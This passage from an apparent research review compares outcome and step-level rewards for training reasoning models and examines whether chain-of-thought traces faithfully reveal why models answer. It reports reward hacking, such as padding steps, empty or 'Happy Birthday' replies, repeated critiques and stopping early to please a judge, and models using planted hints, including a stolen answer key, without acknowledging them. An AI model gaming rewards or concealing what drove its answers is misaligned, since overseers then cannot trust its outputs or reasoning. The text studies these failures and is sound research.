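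Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores and treated the product as the probability that every step is correct. When their scorer chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem, the product led to the right answer 78.2% of the time and the minimum step score 77.6%, so the choice between them made little difference. Wang and colleagues used the minimum.

For continuation scores, Zhang and colleagues found that using the last step's score works better than taking the product or the minimum of all the steps' scores. Each of these scores is already a prediction of how the whole solution will end. If the completer has an 80% chance of success after each of three steps, the solution's chance is 80%, but multiplying the three scores would give 51%. The product and the minimum worked better for labels from people or model judges, which is further evidence that the two kinds of score measure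 different things.

How step scores are combined matters more in training, where the model can change its steps to raise the combined score. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that when training credited each step with a sum of scores, the model learned to write more of the high-scoring "thinking" steps and fewer steps that actually solved the problem. It recommends using the minimum score instead.

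### A step checker for the ten fractions

The ten-fraction model can show how good a checker needs to be. Under a pure outcome reward, striking out digits spread because it gave the right answer 80% of the time, while proper reduction succeeded only 70% of the time. Suppose the developer now rewards an answer only if it is correct and a checker accepts its steps. When the trace openly shows the trick, the checker catches it half the time. It also wrongly rejects a tenth of the valid solutions. The average rewards become

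$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.40 \quad \text{for the trick}, \qquad 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63 \quad \text{for proper reduction}$$

If the model initially uses each method half the time, the slope changes from +0.025 to about −0.06. A checker that misses half the cases is enough to make the trick fade.

More generally, let $d$ be the share of right answers reached by the trick that the checker catches, and $w$ the share of right answers reached by valid work that it wrongly rejects. With $q$ and $p$ again standing for the success rates of the trick and of proper reduction, training discourages the trick when

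$$q(1-d) < p(1-w), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad d > 1 - \frac{p(1-w)}{q}$$

With the numbers above, $d$ only has to exceed 0.21. If the checker wrongly rejected 30% of valid work instead of 10%, $d$ would have to exceed 0.39. When both methods succeed equally often, the condition becomes $d > w$, so the checker must reject the trick more often than it rejects valid work.

Wrong answers earn nothing in this scheme, so the checker affects the reward only when the answer is right. Continuation labels fail in those cases. The next table applies the model to the ProcessBench results. It sets $d$ to the share of flawed solutions with right answers in which each scorer located the error, and $w$ to the share of sound solutions in which it marked an error.

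| Source of the scorer's labels | $d$ | $w$ | Trick earns | Proper reduction earns | Effect on the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.67 | Grows |
| People, PRM800K | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.63 | Shrinks |
| Continuations and judge in agreement | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.62 | Shrinks |

These figures are only illustrative. They come from a mix of mathematics problems much harder than reducing fractions, and a scorer that detected an error but placed it at the wrong step got no credit. Still, the table suggests that a step scorer can reverse the effect of an outcome reward even if it is far from perfect, and that one trained only on continuations may not reverse it at all.

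### Missed errors and rejected valid work

Even a scorer trained on careful human labels can miss mistakes that sound natural. In an example from Lightman and colleagues, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the task is to find the chance that the two bags end up with the same contents. The model's solution counts 30 possible exchanges, says that five of them swap balls of the same colour, and answers 1/6. But when Bob chooses, his bag holds two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so there are ten such exchanges and the answer is 1/3. The scorer accepted the faulty step. A check of the final answer would have caught this mistake, but if a similar one happened to lead to the right answer, both checks would pass it.

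When every step has to pass, a checker is more likely to reject a valid solution the longer it is. If the checker rejects 1% of valid steps independently, it rejects about 10% of valid solutions with ten steps and 39% of those with fifty.

Some of these rejections follow from the labelling rules. The rules for PRM800K let a step pass only if its computations were easy to verify. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step scoring beyond mathematics, similarly counts a step as bad if it takes extensive effort to verify. Such rules are meant to keep a scorer from approving what it cannot check, but they also penalise correct steps that are hard to verify. DeepSeek had similarly worried that human patterns of reasoning would hold a model back.

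A proof checker can reject a sound step because of a fault in its translation into formal code. In one solution that *LeanPRM* examines, a step correctly uses the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$. The Lean translation names the relevant theorem in a form that the installed library does not accept, so the step gets the label "theorem misapplication".

People and programs may also disagree about what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* labels the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. As training continued, the number of times the *LeanPRM* scorer flagged an earlier step than ProcessBench did rose from 158 to 379. *LeanPRM* suggests that the difference in rules explains this, but has not tested this directly.

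### Models that learn what the scorer likes

The rates $d$ and $w$ describe a scorer at one moment, and they can get worse as training pushes the model towards outputs that the scorer misjudges.

*ScalePRM* reports this happening in mathematics. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, the model split simple operations into more and more small correct steps, which diluted the effect of any bad step. Under another scheme, it put its whole solution into a single step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites other studies that found both patterns, with no gain in answer accuracy. In *Stop Summation*, one model learned to reply to mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all.

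Models that produce judgements can learn the same kind of habit. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a judge by rewarding critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the judge began repeating identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell, and the researchers had to make the similarity checker look for repetition first.

One reward rising as the other falls is a useful warning sign when the developer can also check results. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found this pattern in a model that edits video with software tools. After about 30 updates, the model kept gathering evidence, which its process judge rewarded, but often stopped before committing to a final result. To address this, the researchers reduced the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30, so that it guided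 only the early training. On three of the four task types, the model then scored about the same as one trained on outcomes alone (0.568 against 0.559). On the fourth, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for the model trained on outcomes alone.

When the developer cannot check results, the scorer's scores may be the only evidence of progress. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that testing a model with the same family of judge that rewarded it is circular. It recommends using a different judge, having people check a sample, or using a related measure that a program can verify.

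## Which signal leaves fewer correct answers with invalid reasoning

To compare the two signals, a researcher has to know how often each trained model answers correctly and how many of its correct answers contain a faulty step. Most studies report only accuracy, which a program can measure, because finding faulty steps takes people or an automated judge that people have checked.

### A 2022 experiment on school word problems

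In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind counted correct answers with invalid reasoning under both training signals. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. For most of the trained models, annotators marked the wrong steps in solutions to 200 problems that the model had answered correctly.

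One of these solutions is for a problem that asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The solution includes the statements that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", but its final answer, 12, is correct. The researchers picked it as an especially bad example.

The model that wrote it had learned from outcomes. Its prompt contained five worked examples, and it generated 96 solutions to each training problem, then trained on those that reached the right answer. The basic process method was imitation, which trained the model on step-by-step solutions that people had written for GSM8K.

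The researchers also trained two scorers. The outcome scorer learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer, so it needed no step labels. The step scorer started from the outcome scorer and learned from human labels to predict whether the steps so far were correct. In some experiments, the model trained on the outputs its scorer rated highest. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem, and either a majority vote or a scorer picked one.

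| Training | Solution picked by | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcome scorer as reward | Outcome scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then right final answers | Outcome scorer | 14.2% | 3.7% |
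| Imitation, then outcome scorer as reward | Outcome scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then step scorer as reward | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models in the first two rows are about equally accurate, but the one trained on final answers more often reaches a correct answer through faulty reasoning. Out of 1,000 problems, it would get 765 right, about 151 of them with a faulty step. The imitating model would get 777 right, about 89 of them with a faulty step.

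The exact size of this gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. If a step counts as faulty only when both annotators say so, the rates are 7.9% for the outcome-trained model and 4.8% for the process-trained model. If one annotator is enough, they are 31.7% and 18.0%.

These two rows do not isolate the effect of the reward, because one model practised on its own solutions while the other studied solutions written by people. The difference may come from the human examples rather than from judging steps. The last three rows give a fairer comparison, since all three models began by imitating human solutions and then trained on different signals. Their rates of faulty reasoning are nearly equal, at 3.7%, 3.4% and 3.8%. Once the model had learned from good examples and a scorer was picking its solutions, rewarding steps did not reduce invalid reasoning any further.

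The reward mattered more for models that had not trained on the human solutions. Replacing the plain answer check with the outcome scorer cut the rate from 12.4% to 5.5%. This is surprising, because the scorer had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suspect it learned to predict answers by checking steps, because recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the final answer.

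A scorer can learn this way only if wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers, as they do in most school word problems. A scorer trained on the outcomes of the ten fractions, for example, would learn to mark striking out shared digits as correct. Uesato and colleagues give the same warning in general terms and say their finding may be specific to mathematics.

### Three comparisons from 2026

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* compares the signals directly as rewards, again on GSM8K but with a model of only half a billion parameters. Its process reward is the share of the model's steps whose calculations match those in the dataset's solution, with a penalty for writing more than 1.5 times as many steps as that solution. The training runs differ only in how they weight this reward against a check of the final answer.

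Training with the process reward alone gave 63.7% accuracy on the 1,319 test problems, and training with the answer check alone gave 53.8%. The untrained model scored 33.1%. A mixture with 90% of the weight on steps reached 61.1%, and an even mixture reached 57.4%. A mixture with only 10% of the weight on steps reached 49.3%, which is lower than the answer check alone.

The study also assessed whether the models' reasoning was logically sound on 45 problems, divided equally between easy, medium and hard. The abstract reports higher step validity for process-only training, but the results table shows the opposite. The process-only model's reasoning was valid on only 10 of the 45 problems (22%), compared with 18 (40%) for the outcome-only model, 25 (56%) for the untrained model and 27 (60%) for the mixture that put 90% of the weight on steps.

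The design of the reward is a likely explanation. Matching a calculation to a reference does not test whether one step follows from another, so a trace can earn reward for correct calculations while contradicting itself. The process-only model wrote long traces, and GPT-4o, which classified the errors, often found contradictions in them. A small weight on the final answer may have been enough to keep the model's reasoning consistent.

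These percentages cover all 45 problems, including those with wrong answers, so they only limit what the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning could be. If the process-only model was about as accurate on these problems as on the full test set, it got roughly 29 right, and at most 10 of those had valid traces. It probably got fewer right, because the 45 problems include a larger share of hard ones. With one training run per reward and so few problems, the result is weak evidence about process rewards in general, but it is a good reason not to infer valid reasoning from higher accuracy.

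*VeriGate* combines the signals differently, using only the answer check when a group of attempts includes both right and wrong answers. When every attempt is wrong, the answer check gives the model nothing to learn from, so the method uses step scores instead. The 7-billion-parameter model in the study failed every attempt on 41.7% of the problems in MATH before training and on 39.3% after one pass through the data.

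The study tested models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on six sets of mathematics problems. For the smaller model, average accuracy was 24.8% with the answer check alone, 10.0% with step scores alone and 27.8% with the combination. For the larger model, the averages were 42.0%, 40.9% and 43.6%. *VeriGate* describes the larger model's gain as about 12%, but that figure is the average of the relative gains on the six sets. Most of that average comes from AIME, where the score rose from 6.67% to 10%, equivalent to one more correct answer out of 30.

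When step scores replaced the answer check, the model learned to raise the scores without getting more answers right. *VeriGate* tested for this by grading the solutions with a second scorer that was not used in training. The model trained on step scores alone got 0.51 from the training scorer but only 0.03 from the second scorer. The combined method got 0.20 and 0.14, respectively.

This supports the claim that the combination is harder to exploit, but it is weak evidence about correct answers with invalid reasoning. Under 2% of the graded solutions had the right answer, and the comparison did not include a model trained on outcomes alone. The second scorer was also Math-Shepherd, and a scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's continuation labels had missed nearly all the errors in ProcessBench solutions with right answers.

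Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, use both kinds of label to train the scorer. Their method allows for a solution that goes wrong and then recovers. For each step $t$, the scorer estimates a break probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was valid so far, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it fixes an earlier error. If $p_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$, then

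$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t$$

with $p_0 = 1$. Suppose the first step has a break probability of 0.1, so $p_1$ is 0.9. The second probably contains a mistake, with a break probability of 0.8 and no chance of repair, which brings $p_2$ down to 0.18. If the third step has a break probability of 0.1 and a 0.7 chance of correcting the mistake, $p_3$ rises to about 0.74.

Human labels train the scorer on individual steps, while a right or wrong final answer trains it only on the last value of $p$. Because that value depends on every step, training on it also affects how the scorer judges earlier steps, and can make it misjudge them. To predict the right answer of 1/4 for 16/64, the scorer has to treat striking out the sixes as harmless or treat a later step as correcting it. Gan and colleagues reduce this risk by using solutions that a language model had filtered to remove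 doubtful cases.

They then trained a model with the 4-billion-parameter scorer, using it only when every attempt at a problem was wrong, as *VeriGate* does. The table gives the trained model's average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems and the scorer's result on ProcessBench.

| Labels used to train the scorer | Accuracy of the trained model | Scorer's result on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
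| No scorer, answer check only | 63.0% | – |
| Step labels only | 59.8% | 58.3 |
| Final-answer labels only | 61.6% | 56.2 |
| Both | 65.4% | 65.8 |

The model scored 59.2% before this training, so the scorer trained only on step labels removed most of the benefit of the answer check. The scorer trained only on final answers removed less of it but was slightly worse at finding errors. The comparison is not entirely fair to step labels, because the standard mixture contains three solutions with final-answer labels for every one with step labels.

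The advantage of using both signals depends heavily on AIME, where accuracy was 23.3% with the answer check alone and 38.9% with both. On the other five sets, accuracy averaged 70.9% with the answer check alone and 70.7% with both.

Nobody checked the trained model's reasoning in this study. ProcessBench tests only the scorer, and a better scorer might not produce a model that makes fewer errors. Of the three 2026 comparisons, only *Reward Granularity in RLVR* measured the validity of the reasoning each reward produced. All three found that a mixture can beat an answer check alone on accuracy, although in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* this depended on the weights.

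### Graded proofs

The two signals should agree on proofs. The problem already states the conclusion, so a model gains nothing by guessing it, and a proof is correct only if every step is. A reward for the whole proof is therefore both an outcome reward, because it judges the finished product, and a process reward, because it depends on every step. But it gives no partial credit, so a proof with one invalid step out of twenty gets 0, the same as a proof with no valid steps.

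In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on proofs in ordinary mathematical language. DeepSeek had earlier rewarded R1-Zero for final answers, an approach that Shao and colleagues argue has reached its limits. Models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and they tend to approve invalid proofs when asked to check them.

The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs and had mathematicians grade a sample of model-written attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. They then trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and predict the mathematicians' grade. If the true grade is $s$ and the verifier's is $s'$, its reward is

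$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This reward has the same weakness as rewarding a model for its final answer, because a verifier can reach the right grade through invalid reasoning. Suppose a proof that 16/64 equals 1/4 strikes out the sixes, and the mathematicians give it 0. A verifier that also gives it 0, but on the grounds that 64 is not divisible by 16, gets the full reward even though its objection is false.

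Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to check whether the faults the verifier lists are real and justify the grade, which they call meta-verification. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the second grader's score raised the average quality of its critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting grades stayed the same. Testing the grades alone would not have shown the improvement. However, the second grader also produced the quality scores, so the improvement partly measures how well the verifier learned to write critiques that this grader scores highly.

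The model that writes proofs must also assess its own work. The verifier's grade for the proof makes up 76% of the model's reward, and the quality of the self-assessment makes up the other 24%. A model that submits a worthless proof and accurately describes its faults gets a reward of 0.24, but it gets nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it submits.

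For the hardest problems, the researchers ran the verification up to 64 times on each proof. If a single check has a 5% chance of detecting a subtle error, 64 independent checks have a 96% chance of detecting it at least once. Repetition does not help with errors that the verifier can never detect, so mathematicians also graded the best proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a difficult competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant.

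These results are strong evidence that a developer can train a model on judgements of whole arguments, at least in competition mathematics. Shao and colleagues did not train a matching model on final answers alone, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the reward. Mathematicians also had to provide the first grades, although automatic labels replaced these in the last two rounds of training.

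### Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker such as Lean removes the need to trust a learned verifier's judgement of each step. Lean accepts a complete formal proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Writers can mark a gap with the word "sorry", so a finished proof should not contain it. Quartz (2026) reported that the word did not appear in the formal proofs OpenAI released in August 2026 for ten long-standing problems.

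On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a much larger collection, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the company released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

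OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Lean would reject a formal derivation that depended on a wrong sign, but a reader of ordinary mathematical prose can easily miss the error. OpenAI had already warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

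Lean confirms only that a formal proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement expresses what the mathematicians meant. By default, Lean treats the numbers in "36/64 = 3/4" as whole numbers and discards remainders when it divides. Both sides are then 0, so Lean accepts the equation as a theorem, although it is false as a claim about fractions.

People may also be unable to follow a valid argument. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favourite problems in the October collection and found the paper unintelligible. A human grader might reject such a paper even if it is correct, but its style wouldn't affect a proof checker's result.

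A valid proof also does not show how the model found it, just as court records could establish that Waters was a felon without showing that Dadson knew it. OpenAI released little that would help to reconstruct the model's reasoning. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the collection includes summaries of that reasoning for only ten of the 372 families, and the summaries are abridged.

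### How far the results carry beyond mathematics

For problems with short answers that a program can check, the evidence favours keeping the answer check and adding some judgement of the steps. Removing the answer check is risky, since it led models to exploit the scorer in *VeriGate*, and the process-only model in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* had the fewest valid traces. Evidence that step-level training reduces invalid reasoning behind *correct* answers comes mainly from Uesato and colleagues. Their results suggest that good worked examples and a learned scorer matter more than whether the scorer's labels describe steps or answers. Their experiment used easy problems and a model from 2022, so it would be worth repeating with human graders and a current model.

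If only the answer matters, outcome rewards require much less human-provided text. Uesato and colleagues estimate one to four tokens per problem for a final answer, compared with hundreds for a full solution. But sound reasoning can be useful even to someone who only wants answers, because it helps them tell when a model is likely to be wrong. When the models could decline the 30% of problems they were least sure of, the error rate on the rest fell about fivefold for the imitating model and threefold for the one trained on final answers.

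The case for judging steps should be stronger when answers are easy to guess, as in multiple-choice medical questions. Bad reasoning often leads to the right option there, so a scorer that learns from outcomes will be less likely to learn to check the steps. This prediction follows from how the scorers learn, but none of these studies tested it.

Many tasks have no reliable answer to check. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained on its users' reported satisfaction. Manipulating a user may improve the rating, whereas a wrong step in a sum usually makes the answer wrong. They therefore expect the two signals to diverge more outside mathematics. A scorer trained on satisfaction could learn to give high scores to manipulation, just as one trained on the ten fractions would give high scores to striking out digits.

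They suggest that developers could instead have people judge each of the assistant's actions separately, much as MONA does, so that the assistant gains no reward from changing what users want. The argument is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, and the approach requires judges who understand the actions. In chip design, for instance, a developer can measure a layout's power consumption and area without knowing why the layout works, but judging each design decision takes an expert. Mathematicians could tell DeepSeek whether a fault in a proof was real. For advice about a business or a personal dispute, even experts may disagree about whether a step is faulty, and a step scorer would learn from their conflicting judgments.

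## Whether a written trace reveals why a model answered as it did

A model can recall that 16/64 is 1/4 and then write out a division of both numbers by 16. Every step is valid, but the trace is not faithful, because the division did not produce the answer. A trace can also faithfully report an invalid method.

The table gives an example of each combination of validity and faithfulness. The triangle and trigonometry problems come from a position paper by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

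| | Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid steps** | A model finds the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm by working out the third side, 13 cm, and adding. This calculation produces its answer, 30 cm. | A model copies 30 cm from a note in the prompt, then writes the same calculation and does not mention the note. |
| **Invalid steps** | A model gets 1/4 from 16/64 by striking out the sixes, and its trace shows the strike. | A prompt suggests that the answer to a trigonometry problem is 4. The model works backwards from 4 and invents arithmetic that leads to it. |

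A grader who sees only the steps must give the two solutions in the top row the same score. The grader would also score the model that openly struck out digits lower than the one that copied its answer and presented a sound calculation to hide the copying.

Barez and colleagues define faithfulness more broadly. They require that the steps matter to the answer, that the answer depends on them, that the trace includes every critical cause, and that the reasoning is sound. They say soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model may reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, but they also call all four conditions jointly necessary. If soundness were necessary, the digit-striker's trace could not be faithful, even if it showed the trick in full.

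### Adding a hint

The most common test of faithfulness plants an influence and looks for it in the trace. A researcher asks a model a question and records its answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether the new trace acknowledges the hint. The disclosure rate is

$$\frac{\text{switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

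If a hint changes 20 of 100 answers and 14 of the traces for those 20 acknowledge the hint, the acknowledgment rate is 70%, because the calculation excludes the 80 unchanged answers.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions, even when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the position. An online critique, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes the experiment as comparing similar cases in which the bias changes the answer but appears in no trace. If the trace alone determined the answer, the bias could not have had that effect.

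*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the idea to models trained to write long traces. It used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, a claim about the model's own earlier answer, and an answer key obtained without permission. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which repeats the design, reports that when a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. A 2026 paper on corrupted reasoning steps, summarizing the same study, puts the rate below 20%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

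Chen and colleagues also tested outcome rewards. Young reports that these rewards improved disclosure only modestly before the improvement levelled off. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, they acknowledged doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. This is unsurprising, because an outcome reward gives the model no reason to mention a hint.

A low disclosure rate does not always mean that traces are misleading. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that researchers wrongly treat a trace as unfaithful when it leaves out a hint. Doing so assumes that a model's internal computation can be written out neatly as a series of steps, which may not be possible.

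Chance can also produce a switch. If a model guesses at random among four options, then in 3 of every 16 pairs of runs it misses the hinted option the first time and picks it the second time. The hint had no influence in those cases, so a trace that didn't mention it would be accurate.

### Disclosure by twelve models

Young gave the six kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times in about 36,000 hinted runs. That count of switches excludes one kind of hint, which only reordered the options and so added no text for the model to mention in its trace.

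Young measured disclosure in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, a program searched for telltale phrases and counted any match as disclosure, and three other models judged the remaining traces.

| What the hint told the model | Claude judge | Phrase search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
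| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question listed this answer as the key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had taken this answer from a key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

On the first measure, models were least open about social pressure and most open about breaking rules. On the second, they were most open about the professor's opinion, which ranked second-lowest on the first. Part of the difference is a matter of definition, because a model can mention a hint without disclosing that it relied on it. For example, it may report the professor's view but argue for the same answer on other grounds, without ever saying that the opinion mattered. Nobody labelled the traces by hand to find out which method was more accurate.

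Disclosure also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and size explained little of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the Claude judge and 94.8% with the other method, compared with 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader standard for acknowledgement may explain the gap. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the hints and the judging method as well as the model, so comparing rates from different studies is risky.

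Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used the same runs to compare the trace with the reply that a user sees. Young searched both for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted answer.

| | Reply contains hint words | Reply does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace contains hint words** | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| **Trace does not** | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In these cases, hint words appear in 88% of the traces but only about a third of the replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B is an extreme case, with hint words in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 replies. On this evidence, the trace is much more informative than the explanation in the reply.

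Young calls the word search conservative because it misses paraphrases, but it can also produce false matches. Its search terms include "consistent" for the hint about an earlier conversation and "source" for the hint about tags. A trace thousands of tokens long may well contain such words by chance, for example in a remark that a result is consistent with option B, so the 88% may be too high.

### Cutting and corrupting the trace

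A researcher can also change the trace itself, rather than plant an influence, and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

The first test cuts the trace off after each sentence and immediately asks for an answer. The second replaces one sentence with a mistaken version and lets the model continue. One question said that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the change clearly affected the answer, because the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

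The results varied with the task. On algebra word problems, the model's answer with no trace differed from its answer with the full trace more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it differed less than 10% of the time. A trace can also influence answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, traces raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers were the second most sensitive to cuts in the trace.

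The other two tests check whether a trace could help for reasons other than its content. Replacing the trace with rows of dots gave the model as much extra text to process but no gain in accuracy, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. Paraphrasing the trace barely changed performance, which suggests that the model was not storing information in the exact wording.

If the answer stays the same when the trace is cut short, the model probably didn't need the rest of the trace, but the trace may still be accurate. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning can be faithful or unfaithful whether it is written before or after the model settles on an answer. For example, a model that can add 5, 12 and 13 without writing anything may still write out exactly the addition it performed.

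An early-answer test can also count a trace as faithful when it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, asked four recent models to answer 100 school word problems with and without a trace, and scored a trace as faithful if the two answers differed. GPT-5.2 scored 0.54, DeepSeek-v3.2 0.44, Claude Opus 4.5 0.27 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.26.

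Claude's score rose to 0.89 when Mehta drew five traces per problem instead of one. The score is the share of individual traces that changed the answer, so drawing more traces in the same way shouldn't change it much. The increase looks more like a measurement error than a change in Claude's reasoning.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) extended the test with mistakes. They took solutions in which a model had reached the right answer, corrupted one step, and deleted everything after it. They then made the model continue from there, because asking for the answer in a separate message would have let it start again from the question. They sorted the results by whether the model ignored the corrupted step, openly corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer.

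For Google's Gemma-2-9B, corruption led to wrong answers more often on harder tasks. The rate was 3.9% on school word problems (where the model normally gets 86.5% right), 22.3% on MMLU (normally 74.8%), and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (normally 57.9%). The researchers had used different kinds of corruption on different tasks, so they also tested changes to numbers on hard multistep arithmetic. These changes led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, about 16 times the rate on school problems, which suggests that the difference was due mainly to the task and not to the kind of corruption.

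Some of the wrong answers on hard tasks may not be due to the corrupted step, since a model that is right only 58% of the time could fail on a second attempt without any interference. Jia and Mu acknowledge that the cause of an error can be unclear, but they found that words from the corrupted step appeared more often in continuations that went wrong, which suggests that the step often caused the error.

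An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. A model can reach the right answer by ignoring a corrupted step or by correcting it ("wait, the problem says 3"), but only the correction clearly shows that the model read its own trace. Automated judges were poor at telling these cases apart, and classified between 4% and 89% of the right answers as ignoring the step, depending on the judges' instructions. By contrast, two human annotators agreed in all 500 cases they checked on whether the model had followed the step to a wrong answer.

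Jia and Mu limit their claim to whether the written steps constrain the answer. The test does not show whether the original trace accurately described the computation behind it. A model can copy a wrong figure from an edited trace because it treats any figure there as correct, so the copying reveals little about where the model's own figures come from.

### Finding the steps that mattered

Corrupting a step puts text into the trace that the model did not write. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid this by sampling. They stop a trace before a given step, let the model finish 50 times, and count how often it arrives at the answer it originally gave. They then do the same with the step included. The importance of step $a$ after text $s$ is the difference

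$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $V$ is the probability of reaching the original answer before the step and $Q$ is the probability after it. The calculation resembles Math-Shepherd's continuation scores, but it measures progress towards whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong.

In one solution to a competition geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. The wording of the two remarks does not show which one mattered. The first, about the problem's set-up, left the probability unchanged. The second, about the coordinates of a point, led the model to find a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

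Du and colleagues tested whether other models, including some trained for the task, could identify consequential steps from the text. They called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than 0.1, which only about 2% of steps did. On solutions with right answers, the trained models scored between 0.065 and 0.10 on a measure of how well they ranked the steps. Chance would give about 0.02, and noise in the estimates limits the best possible score to between 0.51 and 0.64. The trained models did much better on solutions with wrong answers, scoring 0.28 to 0.30 on problems like those in their training data.

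A grader can check whether a step in a written trace is valid, but can tell little from its wording about whether the step contributed to the answer. This makes it hard to reward the steps that produced a right answer.

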